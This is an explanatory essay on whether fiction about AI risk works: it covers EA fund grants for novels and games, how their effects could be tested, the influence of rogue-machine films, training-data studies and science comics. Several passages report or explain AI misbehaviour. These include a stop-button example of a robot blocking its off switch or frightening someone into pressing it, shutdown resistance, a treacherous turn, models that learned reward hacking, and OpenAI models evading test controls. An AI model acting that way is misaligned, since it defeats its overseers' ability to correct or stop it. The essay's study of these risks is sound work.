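The Long-Term Future Fund supported projects meant to reduce existential risk. It belonged to EA Funds, part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Most of its grants went to researchers and students, but it also paid for fiction.

A fund manager set out the case for writing stories to influence policy in *Apply to Effective Altruism Funds now*. The examples include Ayn Rand's novels, which helped to spread free-market ideas, and Francis Bacon's unfinished utopia *New Atlantis*, which many people credit with inspiring the Royal Society. These claims resemble the one about *WarGames* but cover much longer periods. The Royal Society began in 1660, more than thirty years after Bacon's book appeared, and its founders had many other reasons to form a scientific society. The examples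 are also all successes, and leave out the many utopias that had no such influence.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report lists $20,000 for Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg to write fiction about existential risk. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, recommended the grant because he admired Dixon-Luinenburg's earlier work and because nobody else had applied to do anything similar. Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund*, a list of grants from that November, includes the same sum for fiction by the same writer, which may be a second grant or a repeat listing of the first.

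Two more grants of this kind followed in 2022: $15,000 for Timothy Underwood to write a science fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community, and $100,000 for Conor Sullivan to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Together they made up less than 1% of the $13.0 million that the fund recommended over sixteen months.

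| Project | Money | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for olympiad medallists, 2019 | $28,000, from a private donor | Number of copies given out unclear |
| Fiction on existential risk, 2019 | $20,000, possibly twice | Unclear |
| Science fiction or fantasy novel, 2022 | $15,000 | Unclear |
| Game about the stop-button problem, 2022 | $100,000 | No game two years later |
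| *Seat at the Table*, by 2026 | Amount not public | A finished short film |

The stop-button problem is a good subject for a game because players can learn why it is hard by trying the obvious solutions and seeing how each one fails. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for making tea and nothing if someone presses its stop button. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers respond by giving it 10 points for being stopped, the robot may press the button itself, since that is quicker than making tea. If it gets the points for being stopped only when a person presses the button, it has a reason to frighten someone into pressing it.

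Two years after the grant, Sullivan's company had published no such game. The fund manager who had evaluated the application conceded that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but added that most early-stage software projects fail and that money for them had been unusually plentiful in 2022. Another manager believed that Sullivan had put in the promised hours. By contrast, Darren McKee, who received $50,000 from the fund in August 2022 for a non-fiction book on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Uncontrollable* the following year. Two projects are too few to show which medium is the better investment, but a writer working alone faces fewer possible obstacles than a game developer.

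Even a successful game might not have shown whether stories change AI policy. *Universal Paperclips* (2017), in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and illustrates misalignment well. One sceptic in the effective altruism community could trace no lasting effect to it, while other members said that it had introduced them, or people they knew, to ideas about AI safety. The same people might have met those ideas elsewhere a few months later.

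### Harry Potter for mathematicians

The most controversial proposal was Mikhail Yagudin's request for $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to the winners of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The book, a very long piece of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains little about AI. In it, Harry has grown up with a scientist as his adoptive father and investigates magic by experiment.

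The Long-Term Future Fund's managers only recommended this grant, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, though people often describe it as coming from the fund. A private donor paid before the fund's parent organisation had decided whether to approve it. At about $43 a copy, the money would have covered about 650 books.

The managers hoped to influence a few unusually able people. In the Long-Term Future Fund's next report, Habryka called success in such olympiads one of the best available predictors of who would make progress on AI safety. Critics objected that a book explicitly about effective altruism would be cheaper and more relevant. Supporters could answer that a talented seventeen-year-old is more likely to finish an entertaining novel than a book of moral arguments.

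It is unclear how many medallists received a copy, especially since the 2020 olympiad took place online. A separate Russian project, paid for largely by crowdfunding, has sent the novel to olympiad winners who asked for it. Its organiser reported having contact details for about 1,500 students and former students but no time to follow up with them. Some people who work on AI safety say the novel helped draw them into the field. The organiser thinks this is true of nearly everyone of Russian origin in the field. But if most mathematically gifted Russian teenagers read the novel, most Russian AI safety researchers will have read it too, whether or not it influenced them.

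### Did anyone measure the effects?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these works in a randomised experiment. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed what some of the fund's early grantees had achieved, mostly from public information and without contacting them. Such a review can show whether a book or game exists, but not whether it changed its readers.

The fund asked grantees for progress reports every six months, and its managers have said they wanted to publish more assessments but lacked the time. But in February 2023 they awarded $96,000, nearly as much as the game had cost, for three reports on how organisations can best communicate risk.

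The Long-Term Future Fund will have no further grant rounds in which to improve this record. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers explain that they had decided to step back, and that donors had given the money because they trusted them specifically. The new fund also supports early-stage projects, so it could make a small test a condition of any grant for a film or game.

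### A cheap test

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran an inexpensive experiment in which he randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. One presented experts' warnings, one described machines that take goals literally, one gave an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Twenty of the readers were friends and family. Recruiting the other 80 online cost $125.71, or about $1.57 each.

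Afterwards, 79% of the readers said the text had made them more concerned. The story had the highest average, but differences as large as those between the four texts would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Everyone read a warning, so the study had no comparison group to show how people would have answered without one. Wilson also asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages polite answers.

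Wilson nevertheless concludes that reading had a moderate effect on concern, citing a Cohen's *f* of 0.228. But in this analysis *f* measures only how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it would have been zero if all four had raised concern equally.

A better test of *Writing Doom* could use the same kind of online panel. Researchers would recruit people for a series of surveys about technology. In the first survey, they would include a question about how likely an AI catastrophe is among many others. A week later, they would randomly assign each person to watch *Writing Doom*, watch an unrelated comedy of the same length, or read an article making the film's argument without a story. Participants would answer the same questions immediately afterward and again after four weeks.

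Asking the questions beforehand as well saves a great deal of money because the study needs fewer people. A simple comparison needs 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If people's first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variation, so about 200 people per group are enough. Starting with 250 per group would leave room for a fifth of them to drop out.

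If the three sessions take 3, 35 and 5 minutes, participants earn $12 an hour, and the recruitment company adds a third to the bill, each person would cost about $11.50 and 750 people about $8,600. That is less than one of the institute's prizes and less than a tenth of the price of the game. The researchers' time would cost extra, but a university student could run the study as a dissertation.

Several details would decide whether the results were worth having:

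- The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who stopped watching, so that the groups stay comparable.
- People should also rate dangers unrelated to AI, such as pandemics, to show whether the film had made them gloomier about everything.
- At least one question should involve a cost, for example whether to give part of a bonus payment to a charity working on AI safety.
- The researchers should publish their questions and planned analysis before they begin, so that they cannot pick out the best result afterwards.

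The comparison with the article would be the least conclusive, because stories usually outperform plain messages by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and a test of this size might well miss a difference that small. But a funder choosing between a film and an essay would still learn whether the film was much better, as it would need to be to justify its higher cost.

Paying people to watch also makes the test less realistic. Researchers could instead invite a random half of a large panel to watch the film at home and then compare everyone invited with everyone else. But if only one in five accepted, an effect of 0.2 SD among viewers would shrink to 0.04 SD across the invited group, and the study would need 25 times as many people. It makes sense to start with the paid version, because a film that doesn't affect people who watch it to the end won't affect those who stop early. The same design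 would suit a game or Nicky Case's illustrated series on AI safety.

Funders could object that average opinion is the wrong target. If one in 10,000 of *Writing Doom*'s views led someone to become a safety researcher, the film would have produced 120 researchers, and a study of 750 people would probably include none. This is a reasonable argument for funding such work, but it makes the claim of success almost impossible to refute.

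Even with an exceptional audience, it would have been hard to test whether the olympiad books led more people into AI safety, because so few people enter the field. Organisers could have drawn lots for the copies and compared the later careers of those who received one and those who didn't. But if the novel doubled the share who went into AI safety from 2% to 4%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 1,100 people in each group, and the grant would have bought only about 650 books. A lottery could still have shown whether recipients read the book, looked up its author's other work, or applied to a summer school on AI safety within a year. Those outcomes are more common, and organisers could have checked some of them from application records instead of relying on people's memories of what inspired them.

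## Do stories about rogue machines mislead the public?

The Future of Life Institute pays for new stories about AI partly because it thinks the old ones mislead people. It fears that audiences will look for the wrong danger or laugh at the right one. Researchers who doubt that AI could ever threaten humanity complain about the same films, usually starting with *The Terminator*, but they fear that audiences will take an imaginary danger seriously. The same film could mislead different viewers in each of these ways.

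### Malice, robot bodies and sudden revolt

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held four workshops for more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists and policymakers. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), concludes that AI in English-language stories usually has a human body and brings either a wonderful future or a terrible one. It has a body because films need actors and audiences sympathise more easily with a person than with a program. Many British newspapers illustrate articles on AI safety with a Terminator.

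The report warns that false fears could lead to needless regulation and crowd out discussion of existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. It bases these warnings on what people said at the workshops, not on measurements of public opinion. The society's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), calls for more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That goal is different from accuracy, since an accurate film about AI might well reduce public confidence.

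Science fiction is bound to contain some inaccuracy because, as Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, it tells dramas for a human audience and does not try to forecast technology. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a film whose hero overcomes his prejudice against household robots. The robots represent mistreated people, so the film is not a guide to future relations with machines. Čapek's *R.U.R.* is similarly a play about workers, so it is not evidence that overworked machines will come to resent their owners.

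Some of the sharpest complaints about these stories come from people who take existential risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes a typical news story, with a headline about the rise of robots and a picture of a menacing armed robot, and identifies three mistakes in it. A machine's consciousness makes no difference to the people it harms, just as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. A machine can also harm people without being evil, just as people building a dam can flood an anthill without hating ants. It doesn't need a robot body either, because an internet connection would let it make money, persuade people and pay them to do its work.

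The institute is right that the research argument requires none of these things. When OpenAI's models got past their test controls in July 2026, for example, they had no bodies and were apparently just trying to finish the test. It is harder to call suddenness a mistake, because researchers disagree about it. Bostrom's treacherous turn would be as sudden as anything in *The Terminator*, though quieter, while Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence.

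Sceptics often treat a machine's will to survive as an invention of the cinema. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* questions why anyone expects an intelligent machine to want to take over the world. This is a fair objection to Skynet as most viewers remember it, but it does not answer Omohundro's argument, in which a machine resists being switched off only because it could not otherwise finish its task.

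The robot image can also reassure people for a bad reason. *The case for Terminator analogies* (Yglesias, 2022) quotes a BBC article that played down the danger partly because AI systems were a long way from controlling a body. But Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, starts its war by launching missiles, which it can do without a body.

Yglesias defends the Terminator films. He argues that the relevant event is the nuclear attack, which happens off screen after the military has handed its decisions to a system it does not understand, though most viewers remember an android with a shotgun. The sequels also raise a real policy problem. In the second film the heroes destroy the research behind Skynet, and in the third they learn that they have only delayed it. Yglesias attributes this to military competition, which gives rival countries a reason to keep building such systems. He suggests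 that a safety researcher who is asked "Like the Terminator?" should answer "Basically!" and then explain which part. He admits that he isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

It is unclear how many people hold the false picture, because pollsters usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, not how it would happen. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Hungary. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed that the films exaggerated a real problem, and one student said their truths were "terribly amplified". People who think this way will not expect robot armies, but they may still assume that the real problem is a milder version of a machine revolt, when it could be a different problem.

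### Treating a plot as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time he tried to discuss advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that this is an error even when nobody thinks the stories are true. Someone who hears about a plan for a very intelligent machine and asks, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" is treating the film as a historical case. The war never happened, so it isn't evidence of how such machines tend to behave.

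Yudkowsky admits to having made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had advanced implants but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character.

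A storyteller also has to settle details that a forecaster would leave open. Suppose a film's plot answers ten yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether the machines have bodies and whether they keep people alive. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. If all are equally likely at first, the film's combination has a chance of about 0.1%. Evidence that settled eight of the questions in the film's favour would leave four combinations and raise the chance of the film's to 25%. A forecaster needs nearly all the evidence to narrow 1,024 possibilities to four, and people who begin by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skip that step.

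Starting from a plot can therefore distort a discussion even if everyone ends up rejecting the plot. People who spend an hour concluding that machines will not keep humanity in capsules, as they do in *The Matrix*, learn almost nothing about the other 1,023 possibilities.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how fiction could bias estimates of danger. If fiction shapes people's sense of what is plausible, they will overestimate how likely the scenarios that make good stories are and underestimate the dull ones. For example, few studios would make a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots.

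Correcting for this "good-story bias" does not necessarily make the future look safer. Someone might put the chance of a robot war at 6%, and the chances of a sudden, unforeseen extinction and a gradual loss of control at 1% each. If she decides that films have inflated the first figure and made her neglect the others, she might change them to 2%, 4% and 4%, which would raise her total from 8% to 10%. Someone whose worry came entirely from robot films would lower the total instead.

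Bostrom offered the bias as a supposition, and the evidence since then is only suggestive. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, people thought the more familiar claims about AI were more likely, but those claims may simply have been more plausible.

A stronger version of the charge is that the danger itself comes from fiction. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, writes of the "fictional origins" of AI as an existential risk. This has some historical basis. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred to Butler's *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, also advised Kubrick on *2001*. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Good's argument depends on whether machines can design better machines, not on his work on a film.

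Defenders of science fiction can reply that a plot works as a thought experiment. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than either stone and so should fall faster than both. The contradiction counts against the theory even though the stones are imaginary, because anyone can check the reasoning. Readers can check the logic of Williamson's humanoids in the same way. But people need evidence from real systems, not a story, to tell whether developers will build such machines or fail to notice their mistake.

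*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) makes a similar defence. It concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful technology, but argues that science fiction also helps people consider how plausible such scenarios are. This requires readers to question the story, which absorption seemed to discourage in Green and Brock's experiment. A gripping story may therefore be a poor thought experiment until the reader is no longer caught up in it and can think it over.

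### Warnings that sound like films

Vicsek and Pinter suggest, from their interviews with students, that a real warning about AI may seem silly because it sounds like a film. Many of the students thought the films' scenarios could happen only in 100 or 200 years, and a few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed excessively negative. Vicsek and Pinter also cite Jenny Kitzinger's 2010 critique of the "sci-fi alibi", the habit of explaining away public concern about a technology by blaming science fiction. In British focus groups that Kitzinger studied with Hughes, people mostly used fiction to illustrate their worries, not as a source of facts. If that is typical, discrediting a film does not address the worries people use it to illustrate.

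Some journalists dismissed extinction warnings in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who thought it sounded more like religion than research. Price replies that, in risk management, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain is not worth an umbrella, but the same chance of a crash on every airline flight would mean about a hundred crashes a day.

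Resemblance to a film is also poor evidence against a claim. Science fiction has imagined so many futures that nearly any claim about powerful machines will resemble one of them. If nine in ten false warnings about AI resemble some film, and nine in ten true ones do too, then learning that a warning resembles a film should not change how likely we think it is to be true.

An idea can resemble science fiction and still be true, as the history of nuclear energy shows. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard had read about atomic bombs the year before in a novel by H. G. Wells. But Wells also wrote about a time machine, so resembling his novels did not make an idea true.

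Even if resemblance to fiction is bad evidence, it might still make people dismiss a warning. The few relevant experiments do not show this. Bingaman and colleagues found that support for AI was lowest among people who saw pictures of Skynet and Ultron together with a sentence about the end of humanity. If resemblance to fiction had a strong effect, the pictures should have weakened the sentence. Young and Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" made no measurable difference to most Americans' views of autonomous weapons. However, both experiments questioned the general public and measured support for a technology, not whether people believed a warning. Politicians and scientists have reputations to protect and may be more sensitive to ridicule.

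Fortune (2026) says the extinction claim was long outside "career-safe political speech". AI researchers discussed it for years, but it was largely absent from the Senate. By September 2026, senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were taking it up. Films alone cannot explain this change, because the same films were famous throughout. They may have made the subject easy to mock while AI systems were weak, and the mockery may have become less effective as the systems improved.

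### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, misinformation and exploited workers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also warned against distracting policymakers, while conceding that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that extinction preoccupies mainly rich countries, and that AI already harms people elsewhere.

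Experts whom Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared the concern. One said that the wonderful stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

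Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
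|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

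If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven figures for immediate harm are positive, and the exception, −0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check results like this one, and the fall did not recur. The simple average of the two figures for impact is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, which could plausibly be due to chance but could also reflect a small distraction effect.

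The ratings are also evidence against the idea that extinction dominates people's thinking. In the June experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same. This is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased software, and it suggests that some participants did not take the question literally.

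Hoes was cautious about the result, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments used headlines, and a two-hour film might hold people's attention differently. They also measured concern using questionnaires, where people can raise one rating without lowering another. Legislators have less freedom to do this because their time is limited. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". That briefing might replace one on biased software, or it might interest senators in AI generally and lead to more briefings. To find out, researchers would have to count hearings, laws and research grants over several years.

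Talk of extinction seems to have reached the public too late to distract them from AI's other harms. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no link to their own lives. They report that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, do raise concern. They work partly for campaign organisations and wrote before the surge of interest in September 2026, but if they are right, campaigners who rely on extinction may be wasting their effort more than they are distracting the public.

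### Doom as a sales pitch

Some critics suspect that AI companies welcome talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, connects the warnings with OpenAI's and Anthropic's hopes of selling shares on the stock market at enormous valuations. A technology that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also do routine office work.

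Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation post drew wide attention in September 2026, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio does not claim that the warnings are false, but answers that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product.

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, doubts that talk of doom helps sell AI. He compares the AI companies to a firm whose microwave oven cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners and might kill them. For ordinary customers, the experimental evidence favours Smith, since Americans who read an article on AI's risks in May 2024 became less supportive of developing it. Serazio's own research also counts against his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. If doom attracted customers, some of the commercials would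 probably use it. Investors may react differently, but the experiment and the commercials don't show how they react.

The charge applies more to executives' warnings than to fiction, because a studio makes a film about a rogue machine to sell tickets. Such films could still help AI companies by making very powerful AI easier to believe in.

### Hopeful futures that are hard to picture

Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of other people's stories was that they stop us using our own imaginations. The closest thing to a study of this is a set of interviews by Vicsek and Pinter, who spoke to 30 undergraduates in Budapest between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, none was taking a degree in science or technology, and only 15 liked science fiction. Interviewers asked them to imagine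 a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students really expected to happen.

The students imagined bad futures easily. One described a world in flames, a civil war between people and robots, and then a robot dictatorship, before adding that this was probably from a film whose title he did not know. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand; one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were mostly brief or vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others described the present with more gadgets, such as robots that cook or houses that respond to spoken commands.

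Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", meaning that people can describe bad AI futures in detail but good ones only vaguely. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Some said the good one was easier, but a few of these seemed to be expressing a hope. One said he found it easier because he wanted it to happen.

Fifty of the 60 students interviewed mentioned science fiction spontaneously. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had already brought it up themselves. Another student said that he had not seen *The Terminator*, "and even I am influenced by it". These remarks are good evidence that the students used science fiction to describe AI, but weaker evidence that it shaped their views, because people may also mention a famous film to make themselves understood.

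The interviews also cannot show that films caused the gap. People may find disasters easier to describe on any subject, as storytellers seem to. The Royal Society's report notes that a perfect world makes a dull story because nothing goes wrong in it, and far more people have read Dante's *Inferno* than his *Paradiso*. Researchers could ask the same students to imagine good and bad futures for something that rarely appears in films, such as dentistry. If the gap were just as wide, films about AI could hardly be its main cause.

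Students in the later interviews relied less on films, apparently because they could draw on their own use of ChatGPT and similar programs. They also talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Many still struggled to imagine the future in any detail. The *Robot and Frank* experiment suggests that a story can help, but that film showed students one machine doing household chores, and it would be much harder to show them a whole society.

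Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people who cannot picture a good future with AI cannot debate which future they want. They propose remedies such as "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. A town might decide that by 2045 its doctors should spend twice as long with each patient. It would then ask which tasks AI would have to take over, who would check its work, and what would have to be in place by 2035. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that such exercises rarely get beyond expert workshops, and that the futures they produce may mostly suit wealthy people or technology companies.

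The political harm is still a conjecture. Large majorities of Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, and they said so without pollsters describing a utopia to them. People can agree on preventing a danger without agreeing on the future they want. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that dramatic, distant dangers distract people from nearer ones, but Hoes and Gilardi did not find this effect. The interviews are a weak test of it, because interviewees were asked to imagine very bad futures 50 to 100 years away, which invited dramatic answers.

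### Stories in training data

Stories about rogue AI may also affect AI systems themselves. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, and some researchers suspect that models come to imitate the machines it describes. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed AI systems cheating at their tasks but contained no demonstrations. The models then cheated more, although further training removed the most serious behaviour. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did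 not remove them. In both experiments, the researchers generated the documents about AI for the purpose, so the results do not show how much existing novels and film scripts contribute. Scientific American describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which users who expected a manipulative chatbot tended to get one, but their expectations affected the conversation, not the model's training.

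## Do comics teach science and mathematics, and can they explain AI risk?

Few films about rogue machines explain how a machine would come to have the wrong goal, perhaps because explanations hold up the action. Science comics, which teach or explain science or mathematics, can pause the story for such an explanation. Controlled studies suggest that people learn about as much from these comics as from plain text, and enjoy the comics more. Research on comics about the dangers of AI has barely begun.

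### How comics help or hinder learning

Pictures are most useful when they are part of the explanation. For example, a comic could show that odd numbers, added in order from 1, always make a square. It could start with one tile, add three in an L shape to make a 2 × 2 square, then add five more to make a 3 × 3 square. The *n*th square needs 2*n* − 1 new tiles, which is the *n*th odd number, so the pattern always holds. A line of algebra proves the same thing, but the panels let readers see why it is true.

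Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Do You Get the Picture*, pooled 39 experiments and found that adding graphics to a text improved readers' comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations on average. *Effects of Adding Illustrations to Texts on Students' Science Achievement* (2025) reports larger gains from pictures that organise information than from pictures that only show what the text mentions. Science comics contain many drawings of two people discussing a scientific idea, and these probably belong to the less helpful kind.

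Comics also let readers set their own pace, unlike films in a cinema. The Conversation's *We don’t always read comics in the same way as text* describes an eye-tracking study in which visitors to comic conventions read the opening pages of *Watchmen*. They mostly read the panels in the expected order but often looked back at the previous panel. The researchers think these readers were checking that they had understood it. Someone following an argument about AI in a comic could also look back when a step seemed doubtful.

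These readers were presumably comic fans, though. Newcomers have to learn the conventions, such as the cloud-shaped balloon that shows a thought rather than speech. In *Teaching people to read comics* (Golding and Verrier, 2021), children understood educational comics better after lessons on how to read them. Teachers who give struggling readers a comic because it looks easy may be asking more of them than they realise.

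A character can also ask the reader's questions. In a comic about a dangerous machine, someone can ask "Why not just switch it off?" when most readers are thinking it, and the answer can come in the next panel. An essay can raise the same objection, but a character who is unconvinced by the first answer gives the writer a natural reason to try again.

A comic's story can also interfere with learning. Psychologists call material that is interesting but irrelevant to the lesson "seductive details". In experiments from the 1990s, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had students read about how lightning forms. Students whose version included anecdotes about lightning strikes remembered fewer of the main ideas and were worse at applying them. A comic's jokes, chases and romances could have a similar effect. Absorption in a story, which seems to make it more persuasive, may therefore be a drawback when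 the aim is to teach.

Teachers and students have noticed this problem. *The Effectiveness of Using Comics in Education* (Topkaya, Batdi and colleagues, 2023) collected criticisms from interviews and other qualitative research. Some people said learners could become absorbed in the story and miss the message. Others complained of unclear drawings, tiny lettering and distracting amounts of speech in the panels. The last complaint suggests that a comic can also fail in the opposite way, by containing too much explanation.

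### Comics against text

The best way to test whether a comic's pictures and story help is to compare it with a plain text that has the same content. Two of the four main studies of science comics did this. Comparing a comic with an ordinary lesson cannot show whether the pictures and story help, because the two may also cover different facts or take different amounts of time.

The earliest of the four papers, Hosler and Boomer's *Are Comic Books an Effective Way to Engage Nonmajors* (2011), is about a comic on evolution and the eye. *Engaging Teenagers with Science Through Comics* (Spiegel, McQuillan and colleagues, 2013) used comics about viruses, and *Are science comics a good medium for science communication* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used one about nanotechnology. The newest, *Fin-tastic Fish Science* (Wayne, Kaller and colleagues, 2024), concerned research on fish. Its main results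 appear in Yi's master's thesis from Leiden University, *How do science comics convey scientific information* (2025).

| Study | Readers | What the others read | Same content? | Knowledge | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosler and Boomer | 75 university students | A biology textbook | Same topics only | Similar gains | Attitudes improved most among students from outside science |
| Spiegel and colleagues | 873 teenagers | An essay based on the comic's script | Yes | No difference | More comic readers wanted to read another |
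| Lin and colleagues | 194 adults | A text booklet | Yes | Similar gains | Rose with the comic, fell with the booklet |
| Wayne and colleagues | University students not studying biology | A journal article or a popular summary | Not a matched text | Comic as effective as the article | Only comic readers wanted to read more science |

None of the four found that a comic taught significantly more than the text. A comic that does no worse may still be useful if people who would never open the text will read it. Wayne and colleagues found that students were more likely to finish the comic than the other materials.

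Hosler and Boomer studied four courses at Juniata College in Pennsylvania in the spring of 2009. Three used the comic *Optical Allusions*, in which a brain called Wrinkles loses the single eye that three mythical sisters share and learns about vision while looking for it. The fourth used a standard textbook. Students answered 23 multiple-choice questions at the start of the semester and again two weeks after the unit ended. The median improvement was 5, 4 and 3 questions in the comic courses and 3 in the textbook course. The average gains did not differ significantly.

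Attitudes to biology, measured on a scale from 22 to 110, rose by a median of 5.5 points in the comic course for students from other fields, compared with 1.5 points in the textbook course. Biology students who used the comic in the other two courses improved by only 2 and 1.5 points, about the same as those with the textbook. The students from other fields may have gained more because they started with the lowest opinion of biology and so had the most room to improve. Students' opinions of comics and of biology tended to rise or fall together (a correlation of 0.50), but enjoying the course could have raised both.

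*Optical Allusions* has illustrated prose chapters between its comic stories, so the comparison was also not purely between a comic and a text. Jay Hosler, who wrote and drew the book, taught all four courses, and his enthusiasm for it could easily have affected the classes. Hosler and Boomer acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the drawings mattered, or whether a prose story would have worked as well.

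### Do readers want more science or more comics?

The virus study had a much stronger design. Spiegel and colleagues recruited 873 pupils from required biology classes in six American high schools. Within each class, they handed out the materials in a fixed pattern, starting from a randomly chosen seat, so friends could not choose the same version. Each pupil read either a comic or an essay about influenza or foot-and-mouth disease. A professional science writer had based the essays on the comics' scripts, so both versions contained the same facts, but only the comics had fictional characters and a plot.

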